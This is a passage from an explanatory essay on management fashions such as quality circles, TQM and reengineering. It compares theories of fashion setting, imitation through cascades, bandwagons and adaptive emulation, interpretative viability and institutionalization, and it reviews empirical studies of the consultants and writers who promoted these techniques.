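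Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of public reports that appear at random. If private evidence is 75% accurate, the chance that a line of 1,000 people ends in the correct cascade is 0.81 without public reports, 0.86 with an average of one and 0.98 with an average of ten. They add that a cascade can break if people merely suspect that circumstances have changed.

This might explain why the popularity of quality circles collapsed without any dramatic discovery about them. If most adopters had been copying, a few disappointing stories could outweigh hundreds of corporate adoptions. But firms in the model decide only once, so a reversal means that later firms refuse the technique. Much of the decline in quality circles came from companies that had already adopted them and then dropped them.

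One of the paper's examples is a variety of hybrid corn that reached 84 growers in a New Mexico village in the 1940s. It yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. The economists suggest this may have been a wrong cascade that corrected itself. It is at least as good an example of people trying something and not liking it, and the basic model does not include learning from use.

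### Copying the winners

*In search of excellence*, by the sociologists Strang and Macy (2001), presents *adaptive emulation*, a model centred on that kind of learning. In the model, firms respond to perceived failure by imitating their most successful peers. *From Factors to Actors*, a review of social simulation by Macy and Willer (2001), explains that each firm judges its current practice by its balance sheet and keeps the practice if the result is satisfactory. If not, the firm looks at the "best practices" of others for a new idea, then decides whether to keep the new practice based on the results that follow.

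This rule is reasonable. In an earlier simulation by Bullnheimer and Zeller, which Macy and Willer also review, firms that combined imitation with their own experience did better than firms that only imitated or never imitated. Strang and Macy showed that a similar rule can still trap firms in waves of adoption and abandonment. In their computational experiments, they varied the innovations' real worth, the inequality of firms' market positions and the managers' scepticism.

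In their simulation, waves of adoption appeared even when the innovations were worthless. A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose the results of 100 firms depend only on luck, and half of them do badly in any given year. Five firms use quality circles, and one of them happens to be the year's best performer. The firms that did badly copy it, which raises the number of users to a little over 50. Quality circles did nothing for the leader, but a manager trying to explain its success has no way of knowing that.

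In the following year, about half of the users have a bad year and look to the current leader for another technique. Just over half the firms use circles, so there is a slightly better than even chance that the new leader does too. If so, the disappointed users keep their circles and about 76 firms end up with them. If the new leader uses another technique, the number drops to about 26. Popularity makes another success story more likely, but it can't prevent a sudden fall. Both the rise and the fall happen because firms attribute the effects of luck to the technique. This is superstitious learning in Abrahamson's sense, and it can happen without consultants.

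Strang and Macy's less obvious finding was that innovations with modest positive effects produced the faddish cycles that were most robust to different assumptions about how managers decide. Macy and Willer add that fads were most likely in markets with large inequalities between firms, and where managers were not too sceptical to notice differences in performance.

A plausible reason is that a small benefit can attract adopters without being large enough to keep them. If, for example, quality circles raised a firm's chance of a good year from 50% to 55%, their users would be overrepresented among the leading firms, and circles would spread more reliably than a worthless technique. But 45% of users would still have a bad year, and many of them would drop a technique that was helping them. A technique with a very large effect would probably last, because few of its users would have a bad year.

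The adaptive emulation model makes it harder to tell whether a technique declines because of poor results or because its novelty wears off. Every firm in the model responds to results and none drops a technique out of boredom, yet the adoption curve looks like a fad. The curve is also weak evidence of the technique's value, because each firm acts on its overall results, which depend on many things besides the technique. If adaptive emulation is right, a study of real firms should find profitable companies keeping an old technique while struggling ones drop it, even if it works equally well in both.

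Market inequality makes learning by copying more prone to error. A dominant company can stay ahead for years whatever its management practices, and everything it does may look like a reason for its success. *Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress* (Fang and Denrell, 2021) examines this with a simple simulation. When firms start out evenly matched, the leader keeps changing, so firms that copy leaders encounter a variety of practices. But when one firm starts ahead and stays there, the others mostly copy that firm.

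Some evidence suggests that managers behave roughly as the model assumes. *In search of the Élite* (Strang and Still, 2004) examined the reports of managers in benchmarking teams, which compare their company with others and bring back ideas. The managers described a search that started from a problem, focused on performance and relied heavily on success stories. But they also paid close attention to prestigious firms, which are not necessarily the best performers. Strang and Still therefore revised the model so that firms imitate members of a corporate elite. This brings the model somewhat closer to Simmel's account of fashion, although a manager may copy a prestigious company to learn from it rather than to look like it. Because the evidence consists of managers' own accounts, it may overstate how much they cared about performance.

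### Bandwagons and thresholds

Abrahamson also worked with Lori Rosenkopf of the Wharton School on models in which techniques spread without promoters. In a *bandwagon*, each adoption increases the pressure on the remaining firms to adopt. *Institutional and competitive bandwagons* (Abrahamson and Rosenkopf, 1993) distinguishes two kinds of pressure. Institutional pressure is the fear of looking different when many others have adopted. Competitive pressure is the fear of falling below the average if the technique turns out to benefit the rivals that adopted it. Under competitive pressure, a cautious manager might adopt a technique despite expecting a small loss, much as people buy insurance.

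The model rests on a short formula, which Rosenkopf and Abrahamson (1999), in *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion*, restate and extend:

B = I + A × n

I is the profit a firm itself expects from the technique, n is the number of firms that have adopted it, and A is the ambiguity about what the technique is worth. The firm adopts when B is above zero. A firm that expects a profit adopts at once, but one that expects a loss has a *threshold*, the amount of pressure needed to overcome its reluctance.

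Suppose five firms expect returns of +0.1, −0.1, −0.3, −0.5 and −1.2 from quality circles, and A is 0.2, so each adopter adds 0.2 to the pressure on the rest. The firm that expects a gain adopts first, and the pressure of 0.2 is enough to bring in the firm at −0.1. The pressure then rises to 0.4, which brings in the firm at −0.3, and to 0.6, which brings in the firm at −0.5. It stops at 0.8, which is too little for the last firm. Four of the five have adopted, although three of them expected to lose by it. If the second firm had expected −0.25 instead of −0.1, only the first firm would have adopted. An observer who compared the two industries would see one apparently enthusiastic about circles and one indifferent to them, and might look for a deep cause when the only difference was one firm's expectation.

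The 1999 simulations used 20 organizations that on average expected a loss of 1.0. They produced the most adoptions when the organizations' expectations differed moderately. When the standard deviation was below about 0.4, no bandwagon started because hardly any firm expected a gain. Slightly more disagreement produced many adoptions. Above about 1.0, the number fell again because the gap between one firm's threshold and the next was often too large for the bandwagon pressure to overcome.

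Rosenkopf and Abrahamson then gave more weight to adopters with high reputations, and let firms learn, after a delay, what profits earlier adopters had made. Bandwagons for loss-making techniques still occurred. When ambiguity was low, news of the losses kept most firms out, and when it was high, the news made little difference. At moderate ambiguity, a longer delay let more firms adopt before the losses became known. Reputation also mattered only at moderate ambiguity. If the most reputable firms adopted first, bandwagons went further when reputations in the industry were more unequal.

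American quality circles, which spread before adopters had many results to report, fit the middle case rather well. Greve (2011) found a comparable pattern in data on the spread of a disappointing innovation. Firms copied others' decisions to adopt it, but avoided it once those others had begun using it or had abandoned it. This is good evidence that firms learn from one another's experience as well as from one another's choices. It also suggests that copying alone won't keep a poor technique spreading for long if outsiders can see its results.

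Bandwagon models are weaker at explaining decline. The 1993 paper considered how many organizations would retain an innovation, but the 1999 model leaves out abandonment, which Rosenkopf and Abrahamson explain has much more complex dynamics than adoption. Macy and Willer criticize the 1999 model for showing how firms converge on an inefficient practice but not how that conformity collapses. Adaptive emulation explains the collapse, which is the main reason to prefer it as an account of a complete popularity wave.

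### Where the stories and the new names come from

Firms in these models get their information without effort. In adaptive emulation, they see which firm is doing best and what practice it uses. Real companies do hundreds of things at once, so someone has to judge whether Hewlett Packard owed its success to its quality programme, its engineers or its product line. If journalists and consultants make that judgement, much of what Abrahamson attributes to fashion setters happens before any firm starts copying. Strang and Macy acknowledge the media's role when they call their results relevant to a business community "increasingly marked by media-driven accounts of success."

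Managers also learn by visiting other companies. Still and Strang (2009), in *Who Does an Elite Organization Emulate?*, studied one bank's benchmarking programme. The bank was especially likely to recruit partners that were prestigious or that it was connected to through executives who had changed employers, and these firms strongly influenced the bank after its teams visited them. Ideas can evidently travel between companies by direct contact. However, this was a single bank with the staff to run such a programme, and its managers may have learned from the business press which firms were worth visiting.

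It is harder to explain why new techniques keep arriving. In the simple case of the 100 firms, if no new techniques entered, one would eventually spread to every firm by luck. Every leader would then be using it, so disappointed firms would have nothing else to copy and the waves would stop. An endless series of fads therefore requires a steady supply of new techniques. Abrahamson explains this supply by norms of progress and the promoters who serve them, while a pure theory of copying has to assume it.

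Strang, David, and Akhlaghpour (2014), in *Coevolution in management fashion*, responded by adding consultants to the model. Their consultants, like the firms, have limited knowledge and imitate their most successful peers. They reject the picture of consultants as "rhetorical wizards" who engineer fashions. When a technique booms, low-quality consultants crowd into the market, their clients get poor results, and the technique loses its appeal. The better consultants leave for less crowded niches, where they set off the next boom. The cycles are robust as long as a firm's results depend strongly on which consultant it chooses.

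This is an improvement, because the same process ends one wave and begins another without anyone planning it. It also gives a reason for results to get worse during a boom even though the technique has not changed. But it concedes a lot to the other side by bringing promoters back into the explanation, which leaves in dispute whether they lead demand or follow it. The model also gives no obvious reason for consultants to rename a technique when they could find a less crowded niche by reviving an old one under its old name. Studies of real markets have not settled whether the supply of fashionable techniques and the demand for them rise and fall together. *The interrelation between supply and demand in the market for management fashions* notes that most researchers have examined only one side, and that the few who looked at both reached conflicting results.

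The models also assume that adopters of the same technique all do the same thing. A firm that copies a successful company learns something about the technique only if its own version resembles that company's. The firms Cole saw with hollow "participation" programmes had copied little more than the word.

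## The view that names are loose and practices outlast them

Fashion theory and the copying models both treat a concept as a single thing that a firm either has or doesn't have. A third group of scholars, many of them European, doubts this. They argue that firms using the same name often do quite different things, and that a firm may carry on much as before after dropping the name. If so, yearly article counts show how popular a word was but may be a poor guide to what companies did.

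### Interpretative viability

The Dutch organization scholars Jos Benders and Kees van Veen developed this view in *What's in a fashion* (2001), a reply to Abrahamson's 1996 paper. They define a management fashion as "the production and consumption of temporarily intensive management discourse", together with the organizational changes that this discourse causes or accompanies. Abrahamson had defined a fashion as a shared belief in a technique. Their definition doesn't require belief, so a manager who wants to close a department and calls the closure "reengineering" because head office approves of reengineering takes part in the fashion as much as an enthusiast does.

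They call the looseness that makes this possible *interpretative viability*. A concept has it when its content is ambiguous enough for different users to read different practices into it. Their main example is business process reengineering in the Netherlands. Reengineering was not especially vague on paper, but an earlier study by Benders and two colleagues found Dutch consultants building a less ambitious version. This nearly contradicted the idea of radical redesign, but it was presumably easier to sell to a company that didn't want an upheaval.

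A vague concept can attract more users than a precise technique, which suits only the firms that have the problem it solves. A bank, a hospital and a car plant could each find something in "total quality" that they already wanted to do. Later the vagueness damages the concept's reputation, because people judge the name by everything done under it. Suppose that 100 firms adopt a well-defined quality programme and 30 are disappointed. Another 400 firms use the same name for something else, such as a round of cost cuts, and 200 are disappointed. The failure rate under that name is now 46% (230 of 500 firms), although the original programme still disappoints only 30% of the firms that use it.

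This view offers a different answer to whether results or novelty brings a concept down. The bad results are real, but many of them come from other practices that share the name. A firm whose own programme works well may find that the name has become embarrassing, and it then makes sense to keep the programme and rename it.

Benders described such a case, the Dutch truck maker DAF, in a 2007 interview with the magazine deAccountant, *Managementhypes zijn politiek* ("Management hypes are political"). DAF's employees associated "lean production", a name for Japanese-style manufacturing with little waste, with the years before the company's bankruptcy, so after 1993 DAF used names such as Six Sigma and World Class Manufacturing for nearly the same content. A researcher searching for the words "lean production" at DAF would conclude that the company had abandoned the practice. DAF's reasons for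 dropping the name were also local, since other manufacturers went on using it for years. This is one scholar's account of one company, given to a journalist, but it shows that a name can disappear for reasons unrelated to how well the practice works or how new it is.

The American quality movement showed early signs that misuse could damage a name. Kolesar warned that many companies were practising "partial quality management" while calling it total quality management. He thought this gap between name and practice threatened the whole movement as well as the companies responsible. A review of the literature, *TQM*, found that people arguing about whether TQM works often use the same word to mean different things, so they can all be right about the programmes they have seen.

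Relabelling may also do some good. Van Veen (2002), in *Four views on management fashions*, suggests that a concept's usefulness depends largely on how people use it, and that fashionable concepts may help keep collective management knowledge alive. A new generation of managers might read about worker participation under a new name even if they would never open a book about it from the 1970s.

In the theory, a concept's interpretative viability, or looseness, both widens its market and lets outsiders discredit its name, but the theory doesn't predict when the second effect will outweigh the first. Quality circles were a fairly specific arrangement, and TQM was much looser. TQM reached further into the firms that adopted it, which fits the first effect. The second effect should have made TQM the more fragile of the two, but quality circles collapsed within a few years.

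### How TQM turned into success talk

The organization scholar Mark Zbaracki studied how talk about a concept differs from its use. For *The rhetoric and reality of total quality management* (1998), he followed total quality management (TQM) through five organizations using interviews, internal documents and observation. He interviewed between nine and sixteen people in each, according to AcaWiki's summary of the study. He deliberately chose organizations with little in common except TQM. They included both government bodies and businesses, according to *Rhetoric vs. Reality*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the study. They had adopted TQM for different reasons, trained their people in different ways and were at different points in their programmes.

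Zbaracki found two versions of TQM. The technical version is a set of practices, including statistical methods, and the rhetorical version consists of claims and stories about what TQM achieves. He traced both through three stages borrowed from evolutionary theory. In *variation*, new ideas and tools enter the organization. In *selection*, people take up some of them. In *retention*, the organization keeps what was selected, in its routines and in how its managers describe them.

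Managers hear stories of success from outside and use them to design a programme. Their employees then have to work with the tools, and many of the tools are dropped because some people never really learn what TQM is and others find the statistics intimidating. The stories spread more easily. An organization known for TQM gains standing with customers and others whose support it needs, so managers have good reason to pass on their successes and keep quiet about their failures. In some of the organizations, workers ended up with little idea of what TQM was, even as their managers were presenting it as a success. Managers elsewhere then hear these accounts and use them to design their own programmes.

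As a result, the general view of TQM becomes too optimistic even if nobody lies. If ten firms try a programme and only the four that gain from it talk about it, a manager at an eleventh firm hears of four successes and no failures. The manager may then think the programme is nearly certain to work, when it worked for only four firms in ten.

Zbaracki's study poses a problem for the copying models. Firms in an information cascade would do much better if they shared their evidence, but the study suggests that sharing would help less than expected, because firms share mostly favourable evidence. The study also makes it harder to separate fashion setters from their customers. The managers in it consumed success stories and then produced new ones, so they were promoting TQM too, though they weren't paid to do so as consultants are.

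Zbaracki found the pattern in five very different organizations, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one industry. But he derived his model from those five cases, so they can't also test it, and the study doesn't show how common the pattern was among TQM's thousands of users. The model also explains optimism better than disillusionment. If managers always filter out their failures, they should keep speaking well of TQM indefinitely. That changes only when something happens that they can't filter out, as when some of TQM's prize-winning companies ran into trouble.

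Disillusionment can also build up inside a company, because employees can compare senior managers' speeches with what happens in their own department. *Why Total Quality Management Programs Do Not Persist* (2003) attributes the failure of programmes imposed from the top to the gap between what senior managers say and what the company's units do. The gap depends on how well each unit is managed. One plant may therefore have a working programme while another has one in little more than name, so there is no simple answer to whether the company as a whole has TQM.

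### Translation

Zbaracki calls what happened to the technical side of TQM distortion, which implies that there was a proper version to distort. Scholars who study *translation*, including Barbara Czarniawska and Bernward Joerges, who wrote about the travel of management ideas in the 1990s, would not put it that way. By translation they mean the change that an idea undergoes by moving from one place to another. For a workshop meeting in Japan to be taken up in Ohio, someone has to describe it, and someone in Ohio has to read the description, connect it with a local problem and set up a meeting. That meeting will differ from the original, and a description of it may reach someone else.

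Czarniawska and Panozzo (2008), in *Trends and Fashions in Management Studies*, conclude that people create a fashion while following it. Each copy both repeats and changes the idea. They add that people can negotiate over an idea only if they at least believe they are talking about the same thing. A shared name makes that belief easy to hold, even when it is false.

There are many examples besides the American version of quality circles. In Turkey, an elite group of executives presented TQM as a way to solve the problems of society and individuals as well as companies. Information technology specialists took "knowledge management", the idea that firms should look after what their employees know, as a reason to build new information systems. James Westphal and colleagues have studied how far hospitals adapted TQM to their own needs.

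Czarniawska and Panozzo object to the common view that fashion is a lapse from rational management. They draw on the nineteenth-century French sociologist Gabriel Tarde, who thought that people imitate an idea either because it is better or because of who invented or spread it. They argue that nobody can tell these reasons apart at any given moment, because people mistake the prestige of an idea's backers for quality. This would explain why managers who follow a fashion sincerely report that they are looking for results, as the benchmarking teams in Strang and Still's study did.

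Translation describes what happens to ideas well, but it predicts little. If every adoption remakes the idea, any outcome fits the theory, and the theory doesn't identify which versions will last. Some ideas also spread nearly unchanged. The rule that sets control chart limits at three standard errors is the same in Osaka and Ohio, even if the workers in one plant ignore the chart.

### The puzzle of practices that stay

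Tarde also thought that a successful fashion becomes a custom, which the next fashion then opposes. Much of modern organization theory deals with the first half of that sequence. According to *institutional theory*, a practice becomes an institution when people take it for granted as effective and necessary. Few companies have to explain why they draw up a budget, for example. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that early adopters of a practice usually want to improve their performance, but that once enough organizations have it, later ones adopt it to look legitimate. From then on, giving it up is risky even if it does no good, so widely adopted practices should last.

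Abrahamson's theory starts from the same need to look rational, but because of its norms of progress, it predicts nearly the opposite, that widely adopted practices will be abandoned.

In *Clashing Fashions and Institutions*, Abrahamson, Chang and colleagues (2015) put this disagreement in testable form. They use the *hazard rate*, the risk that a technique disappears at a given age if it has survived until then. If 20 of 100 techniques disappear in their first year, the hazard rate is 20%. If another 20 disappear in the second year, the rate rises to 25%, because only 80 were left. Fashion theory on its own predicts that the rate rises with age, because promoters become keener to replace a technique the longer it lasts. Institutional theory on its own predicts that the rate falls, because each further year makes the technique harder to question. Early American employers tried both company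 churches and paid holidays for their workers. The churches soon went out of fashion, while people now take paid holidays for granted.

Abrahamson and his colleagues assembled 579 techniques for the comparison, which is a great improvement on arguing from quality circles alone. But they define a technique as a label attached to a set of written prescriptions, so a label that vanishes counts as a disappearance even if firms still follow the prescriptions. Benders and Van Veen would therefore regard the comparison as a test of names rather than practices.

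### The work of embedding a practice

In *How are management fashions institutionalized*, Markus Perkmann and André Spicer (2008) argue that neither fate is automatic, and that a practice outlives its fashion when people build it into rules, standards and occupations. They searched for empirical studies of how management practices spread and took hold, and kept 26. They recorded who had done what in each case and sorted these activities into three kinds.

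*Political work* means winning allies and getting the practice into laws, regulations or the policies of powerful organizations. Perkmann and Spicer's best example comes from Cole's research on small-group activities such as quality circles. In Japan, powerful employers' organizations supported the circles, which allowed the Japanese Union of Scientists and Engineers to take the lead in developing them. Swedish trade unions promoted small-group work as being in their members' interest. In the United States, the American Productivity Center tried something similar but couldn't win over the industrialists on its own board. These differences in political support explain the different fates of circles in Japan and America more convincingly than a difference in how much the two countries value progress.

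*Technical work* turns a loose idea into something people can teach and repeat, such as a manual, a training course or an official standard. *Cultural work* connects the practice with wider values and people's sense of who they are. Its most durable form is a profession, because a company that employs a quality manager has someone whose job depends on quality management.

Perkmann and Spicer draw three propositions from the 26 studies. A fashion is more likely to last if its supporters combine several kinds of work, if they bring several kinds of skill, and if the work accumulates over time. Usually nobody coordinates this work. Toyota, for instance, developed lean production and let visitors watch it, but left the promotion to consultants, academics and interest groups.

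TQM had all three kinds of support. Governments and standards bodies backed it, specialists wrote procedures for it, and professional associations formed around it. "Excellence", the fashion Tom Peters and Robert Waterman started with their 1982 bestseller, had gifted speakers and writers but no standards or profession. Reengineering had detailed technical models, but much less effort went into creating professional bodies or a recognized occupation. It changed many companies in the 1990s and then subsided.

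These comparisons are suggestive, but Perkmann and Spicer made them after the outcomes were known, using studies that other researchers had written for other purposes. The causation could also run the other way. If quality methods were saving companies money, people would probably write standards for them and make careers out of them. A practice that did not work would attract less such support and be less likely to last. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compare practices that work equally well but have different amounts of support.

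American quality circles are a useful check on Perkmann and Spicer's argument. They had a large association with annual meetings, which must count as technical and cultural work, yet most large adopters seem to have dropped the circles. Perkmann and Spicer could correctly reply that circles lacked political support, but it is easy to find something a concept lacked after it has failed.

### Joining the two theories

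Aksom (2022), in *Reconciling conflicting predictions about transience and persistence of management concepts*, argues more boldly that fashion theory and institutional theory are both right, because fashion theory explains the rise and fall of media attention while institutional theory explains what organizations keep doing. When the press loses interest in a widely adopted concept, the concept may simply have become too ordinary to write about.

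Aksom divides the life of a concept into three stages. In the first, new concepts compete for attention, and most fail because organizations already have accepted ways of doing things and ignore them. The few that attract heavy media coverage and spread widely become fashions. In the last stage they become institutions, while attention moves to something newer. A company can satisfy both of Abrahamson's norms by keeping its annual budget, which everyone expects, and adding the balanced scorecard, a system for tracking performance with more than financial figures, to show that it is keeping up.

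In this scheme, a concept needs media attention to become an institution, but attention alone is not enough. "Beyond budgeting", a proposal to do without fixed annual budgets, received a lot of attention from business magazines and academics, but few organizations adopted it, so Aksom does not expect it to become an institution.

The distinction between attention and use is sound, and anyone who reads a curve of article counts should keep it in mind. Aksom's stronger claim is that a true fashion can only go on to become an institution. Aksom argues this partly on the ground that the opposite would violate the central postulate of institutional theory, but that is a reason only for someone who already accepts the theory. Quality circles are an obvious counterexample if the surveys of the Fortune 500 are roughly right. One could answer that too few firms had really adopted circles, but by that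 reasoning any concept that disappears was never a true fashion, and the claim can't be proved wrong.

One of Aksom's examples shows how unclear the term "adopted" can be. Aksom describes activity-based costing, a method of assigning overheads to the activities that cause them, both as a routine that most modern organizations take for granted and as a popular example of low adoption in the 1990s and early 2000s. Both could be true if firms adopted it later, but then the attention came well before the adoption, and a peak in the article count is weak evidence of when firms started using the method.

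Perkmann and Spicer's conditional version is easier to defend. They argue that some practices outlast their fashion, and that this is more likely when rules, experts and professions support them. In *On sedimentation in management fashion*, Heusinkveld and Benders (2012) point out an intermediate case, where pieces of an old fashion may remain in an organization and affect later attempts to change it.

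The table compares the predictions of the three views. The last column groups authors who disagree about how much survives, and Aksom expects the most to survive.

| | Promoters produce fashions | Organizations copy one another to learn | Names are loose and practices outlast them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promotes the concept? | Consultants, gurus, business publishers and business schools | Nobody needs to, because other firms can see who adopts it and who is doing well | Consultants, but also adopters, who tell success stories about their own versions |
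| Do poor results come before the decline? | Not necessarily, since a newer concept is enough | Usually, but they may be due to luck or to something other than the technique | Often, but many may come from other practices that share the name |
| What remains when the name fades? | Little, because firms move on to the next technique | The practice survives mainly in firms that are satisfied with their overall results | Much of the practice may survive under another name or none, especially where standards and professions support it |

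## Who promotes a concept, and when they leave

If promoters such as consultants and business writers produce management fashions, they should take up a concept before most managers want it, and its popularity should fall once they drop it. If they mainly serve a demand that comes from elsewhere, they should arrive after managers become interested, and some may still be arriving when managers start to lose interest.

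### Generalists in the boom, specialists afterwards

In *When fashion is fleeting* (2006), Robert David of McGill University and David Strang of Cornell University found that the consulting firms selling TQM during its boom tended to be generalists with weak links to its technical side. After the bust, specialists in quality control made up a growing share of the market. A company that hired a TQM consultant at the height of the fashion was therefore less likely to get someone who understood control charts than a company that hired one later.

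Institutional theory would predict the opposite order, with technical reasons first and conformity later. Jung and Lee (2016), in *Crossing the management fashion border*, attribute the reversal to the speed of fashions. A fashionable technique becomes the state of the art before anyone has tested it, so there is no trial period when only people with technical reasons take part. TQM's statistical methods, however, had specialists long before TQM had a name, so David and Strang describe the later market as a return to technical roots.

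They think the change in who sells a concept helps explain why booms are so fragile and how a practice can survive after its boom ends. Clients of poorly qualified consultants probably get little for their money and say so, which hurts the concept's reputation. The specialists then go on serving the companies that still want the work done. This fits the view that practices outlast the names they are sold under.

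But a change in the mix of sellers doesn't show that their departure ended the boom. Suppose that 100 consultancies sell TQM at the peak, 30 of them specialists, and that 40 sell it a few years later, 20 of them specialists. The specialists' share has risen from 30% to 50%, although a third of them have left too. The generalists may have ended the boom by leaving for something newer, or they may have left because clients had already lost interest. Governing's *TQM Fades PDQ*, a short item based on a *Wall Street Journal* report, summarized the research as blaming consultants for how quickly fads come and go, and repeated the term "fashion surfers" for the opportunists. The term fits the second explanation at least as well, because surfers follow waves they did not create.

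### Which TQM consultancies added reengineering

Jung and Lee examined whether consultancies that sold TQM added business process reengineering when it came along. They used a commercial directory in which American consulting firms listed their services, and followed firms that offered TQM between 1992 and 2004. They recorded 174 additions among the 478 firms that at some point sold TQM but not reengineering. At least 304 firms, well over half, never added reengineering while they were in the data, even though they had an obvious reason to follow the next fashion.

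Adding reengineering was a real change for a consultancy that sold TQM, because reengineering imposes change from the top, relies on information technology and often involves redundancies, while TQM depends on employees' participation. Jung and Lee therefore expected consultancies that did a lot of information technology work to add reengineering, and those that did a lot of human resources work to avoid it. They also expected consultancies to follow other members of their professional associations in choosing which concepts to sell. To measure this influence, they calculated the share of member consultancies selling each concept in every association a consultancy belonged to, then added up the shares for each concept.

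Their model estimates P, the chance that a firm adds reengineering between one edition of the directory and the next:

log[−log(1 − P)] = α + βX

X stands for the firm's characteristics and β for the estimated effect of each. Raising a characteristic by an amount d multiplies the rate at which firms add reengineering by e^(βd). After 1999, for example, β for human resources work was −7.00. The directory then listed 13 kinds of human resources service, so offering one more raises a firm's share of them by 1/13 and multiplies the rate by e^(−7.00/13), or 0.58, a reduction of 42%.

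The table shows the estimates in *Crossing the management fashion border*, converted in this way, for the years before and after 1999, the year Jung and Lee say the reengineering boom ended. An asterisk marks estimates that differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

| Difference between otherwise similar TQM consultancies | Effect on the rate of adding reengineering, 1992–1999 | Effect, 1999–2004 |
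|---|---|---|
| One more kind of IT service | 4% higher | 25% higher* |
| One more kind of human resources service | 13% lower | 42% lower* |
| One more association in which 30% of consultancies sell reengineering | 37% higher* | 29% higher |
| One more association in which 30% of consultancies sell TQM | 22% lower* | 7% lower |

Jung and Lee conclude that consultancies imitated others during the boom and gave little thought to their own competence until it had ended.

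The effects of a firm's skills did get stronger, but the herd effect did not clearly get weaker. For skills, the gap between the early and late estimates is a little over twice its standard error for both kinds of work, which just passes the usual test. That test treats the two periods as independent, which is only roughly right because some firms appear in both. For the herd effect, the estimate for contact with reengineering consultancies fell only from 1.06 to 0.85, while its standard error more than doubled, from 0.28 to 0.63. There were only 51 additions after 1999, compared with 123 before, too few to show whether contacts had stopped mattering. Skills also seem to have mattered somewhat during the boom, since the early estimate for human resources work only narrowly misses significance.

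Another problem with the IT result is that the directory's list of IT services grew from nine to nineteen in the 1999 edition, exactly where Jung and Lee divide their data. Some of the apparent rise in the importance of IT skills may come from the longer list, which would have made it easier to distinguish real IT consultancies from firms that did only a little IT work. The list of human resources services changed less, from eight to thirteen, so the human resources result is safer.

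The herd effect may have another explanation, because consultancies choose which associations to join. A firm already leaning towards reengineering might join the American Production and Inventory Control Society, where many members sell it, and its new colleagues would then appear to have persuaded it. One of Jung and Lee's control variables also provides evidence against simple imitation. TQM consultancies were less likely to add reengineering when many firms in their own city already sold it. Imitation should have made them more likely to add it, so they may instead have been looking for customers and seen that the local market was full.

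Their data show consultancies adding reengineering but not whether they dropped TQM at the same time. A directory entry is also the firm's own description of its business, so a consultancy could list both concepts for years and do very little work on either.

### Who leaves a crowded market

In the consultant model that Strang and colleagues published in 2014, weak consultants spoil a boom, and the better ones leave and start the next.

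The TQM market matches the first part of this quite well. Generalists with weak technical links filled the market during the boom, and Jung and Lee's finding about local competition suggests that consultancies avoid crowded markets. The second part is harder to reconcile with the evidence, which seems to show the good consultants staying. The people with the most relevant expertise in TQM became more prominent after the bust, and consultancies with strong human resources skills, which suit TQM, were the least inclined to add reengineering.

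One way to reconcile the two is to separate general ability from expertise in a particular technique. A large consultancy that can analyse any business problem may do well with TQM in one decade and reengineering in the next. A statistician who has spent twenty years on defect rates has much less to gain from moving. Good consultants can carry a boom from one technique to another, as in the model, if general ability matters more to clients. If technical expertise matters more, the next boom has to start in some other way. In Strang and colleagues' simulations, the strength of the cycles depends on how mobile consultants are and on how clients and consultants find each other, but measuring either in the real TQM market would take data on individual contracts.

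### Whether journalists or academics lead

Business schools are on Abrahamson's list of fashion setters, so it matters whether academics ever get ahead of the popular press. The classic evidence concerns organizational culture, the shared values and habits of a company, which became a popular topic in the early 1980s. In *Cultures of culture*, first published in 1988, Barley, Meyer and Gash (2009) borrowed from anthropology the idea of acculturation, in which a group influenced by another starts to use that group's language. They used early papers to work out how academics and practitioners each talked about culture, then looked for signs that either group had adopted the other's language in 192 articles written between June 1975 and December 1984.

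Academics and people writing for practitioners began with different conceptions of culture. Over time the academics moved towards the practitioners' view, while writing for practitioners showed little academic influence. This is better evidence than article counts because it concerns what people wrote as well as how much. However, both groups may have been responding to the same outside pressure, such as managers' worries about Japan, and the academics may just have had further to move.

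Studies of timing are more divided. Spell (1999), in *Where do management fashions come from, and how long do they stay?*, counted articles on five fashions, including quality circles, benchmarking and pay for performance, and found that they emerged in the popular press before the academic literature. Some also appeared in a specialist sub-field before they spread to general management publications. By contrast, *Popular concepts and the business management press* covers total quality, lean production, outsourcing and reengineering over 18 years and finds no general lag between scholarly and other publications. The patterns varied by type of publication and by concept. Pollach's later comparison of journals also supports the view that there is no general lag.

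Part of the disagreement may be about how to interpret a lag. An academic article can easily spend a year or two in review, so a scholar who became interested in quality circles on the same day as a journalist would appear to be following. Yearly counts also can't show a lead of a few months. Still, none of these studies finds that academics usually start fashions, and the study of culture suggests that they adopted other people's terms. Of the four groups of fashion setters, business schools have the weakest claim to driving fashions.

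### Whether demand came before supply

Abrahamson and Fairchild studied writers on quality circles rather than consulting firms. They call these writers "knowledge entrepreneurs", people who promote or discredit management ideas. They found that different types of knowledge entrepreneurs began, continued and stopped promoting circles at different times, and that this timing explains why the life cycles of fashions differ.

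If researchers measure a wave by counting articles, and promoters write those articles, then the wave rises when promoters start writing and falls when they stop, almost by definition. Showing that promoters drive the use of a technique would require a measure of use that does not depend on their writing. Abrahamson and Fairchild also present their work as a case study for developing theory, so it suggests the claim more than it tests it.

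They also found that historically unique combinations of forces inside and outside the market for management ideas trigger fashions. Abrahamson and Eisenman (2008), in *Employee-management techniques*, follow the usual distinction that chance events set off fads but not fashions. By that standard, the start of the quality-circle wave looks at least partly like a fad.

The history of TQM suggests that demand played a large part in its spread. Jung and Lee credit its early spread to large organizations such as Ford, General Motors, Chrysler, the Department of Defense and NASA, which ran quality programmes themselves and asked their suppliers to do the same. Those suppliers had a reason to take an interest in quality without a guru's persuasion. Applications for the Baldrige award peaked in 1991 and press attention in 1992. The consultants' directory first listed TQM as a service in 1992, but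 it came out only every three years at the time, so firms may have been selling TQM for a while before that. Promoters also played some part early on. Deming appeared in a 1980 NBC documentary about why America could not do what Japan did, years before most suppliers were asked to start quality programmes.

The case that promoters came first is much stronger for reengineering. The idea began to spread right after two 1990 articles, one by Michael Hammer and the other by Thomas Davenport and James Short. By 1993 Andersen Consulting was reporting worldwide reengineering sales of $700 million.

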